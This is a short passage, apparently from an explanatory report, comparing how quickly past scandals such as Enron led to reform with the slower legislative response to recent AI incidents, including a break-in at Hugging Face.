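The recoveries also suggest how long reform might take. The Navy acted within two months, and Congress passed its audit law about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face, so the lack of a new American law was not yet unusual. But Congress passed the audit law only after a second scandal, when investors had already lost billions of dollars. The AI incidents have caused much less visible harm, so legislators may not feel the same pressure until something worse happens.
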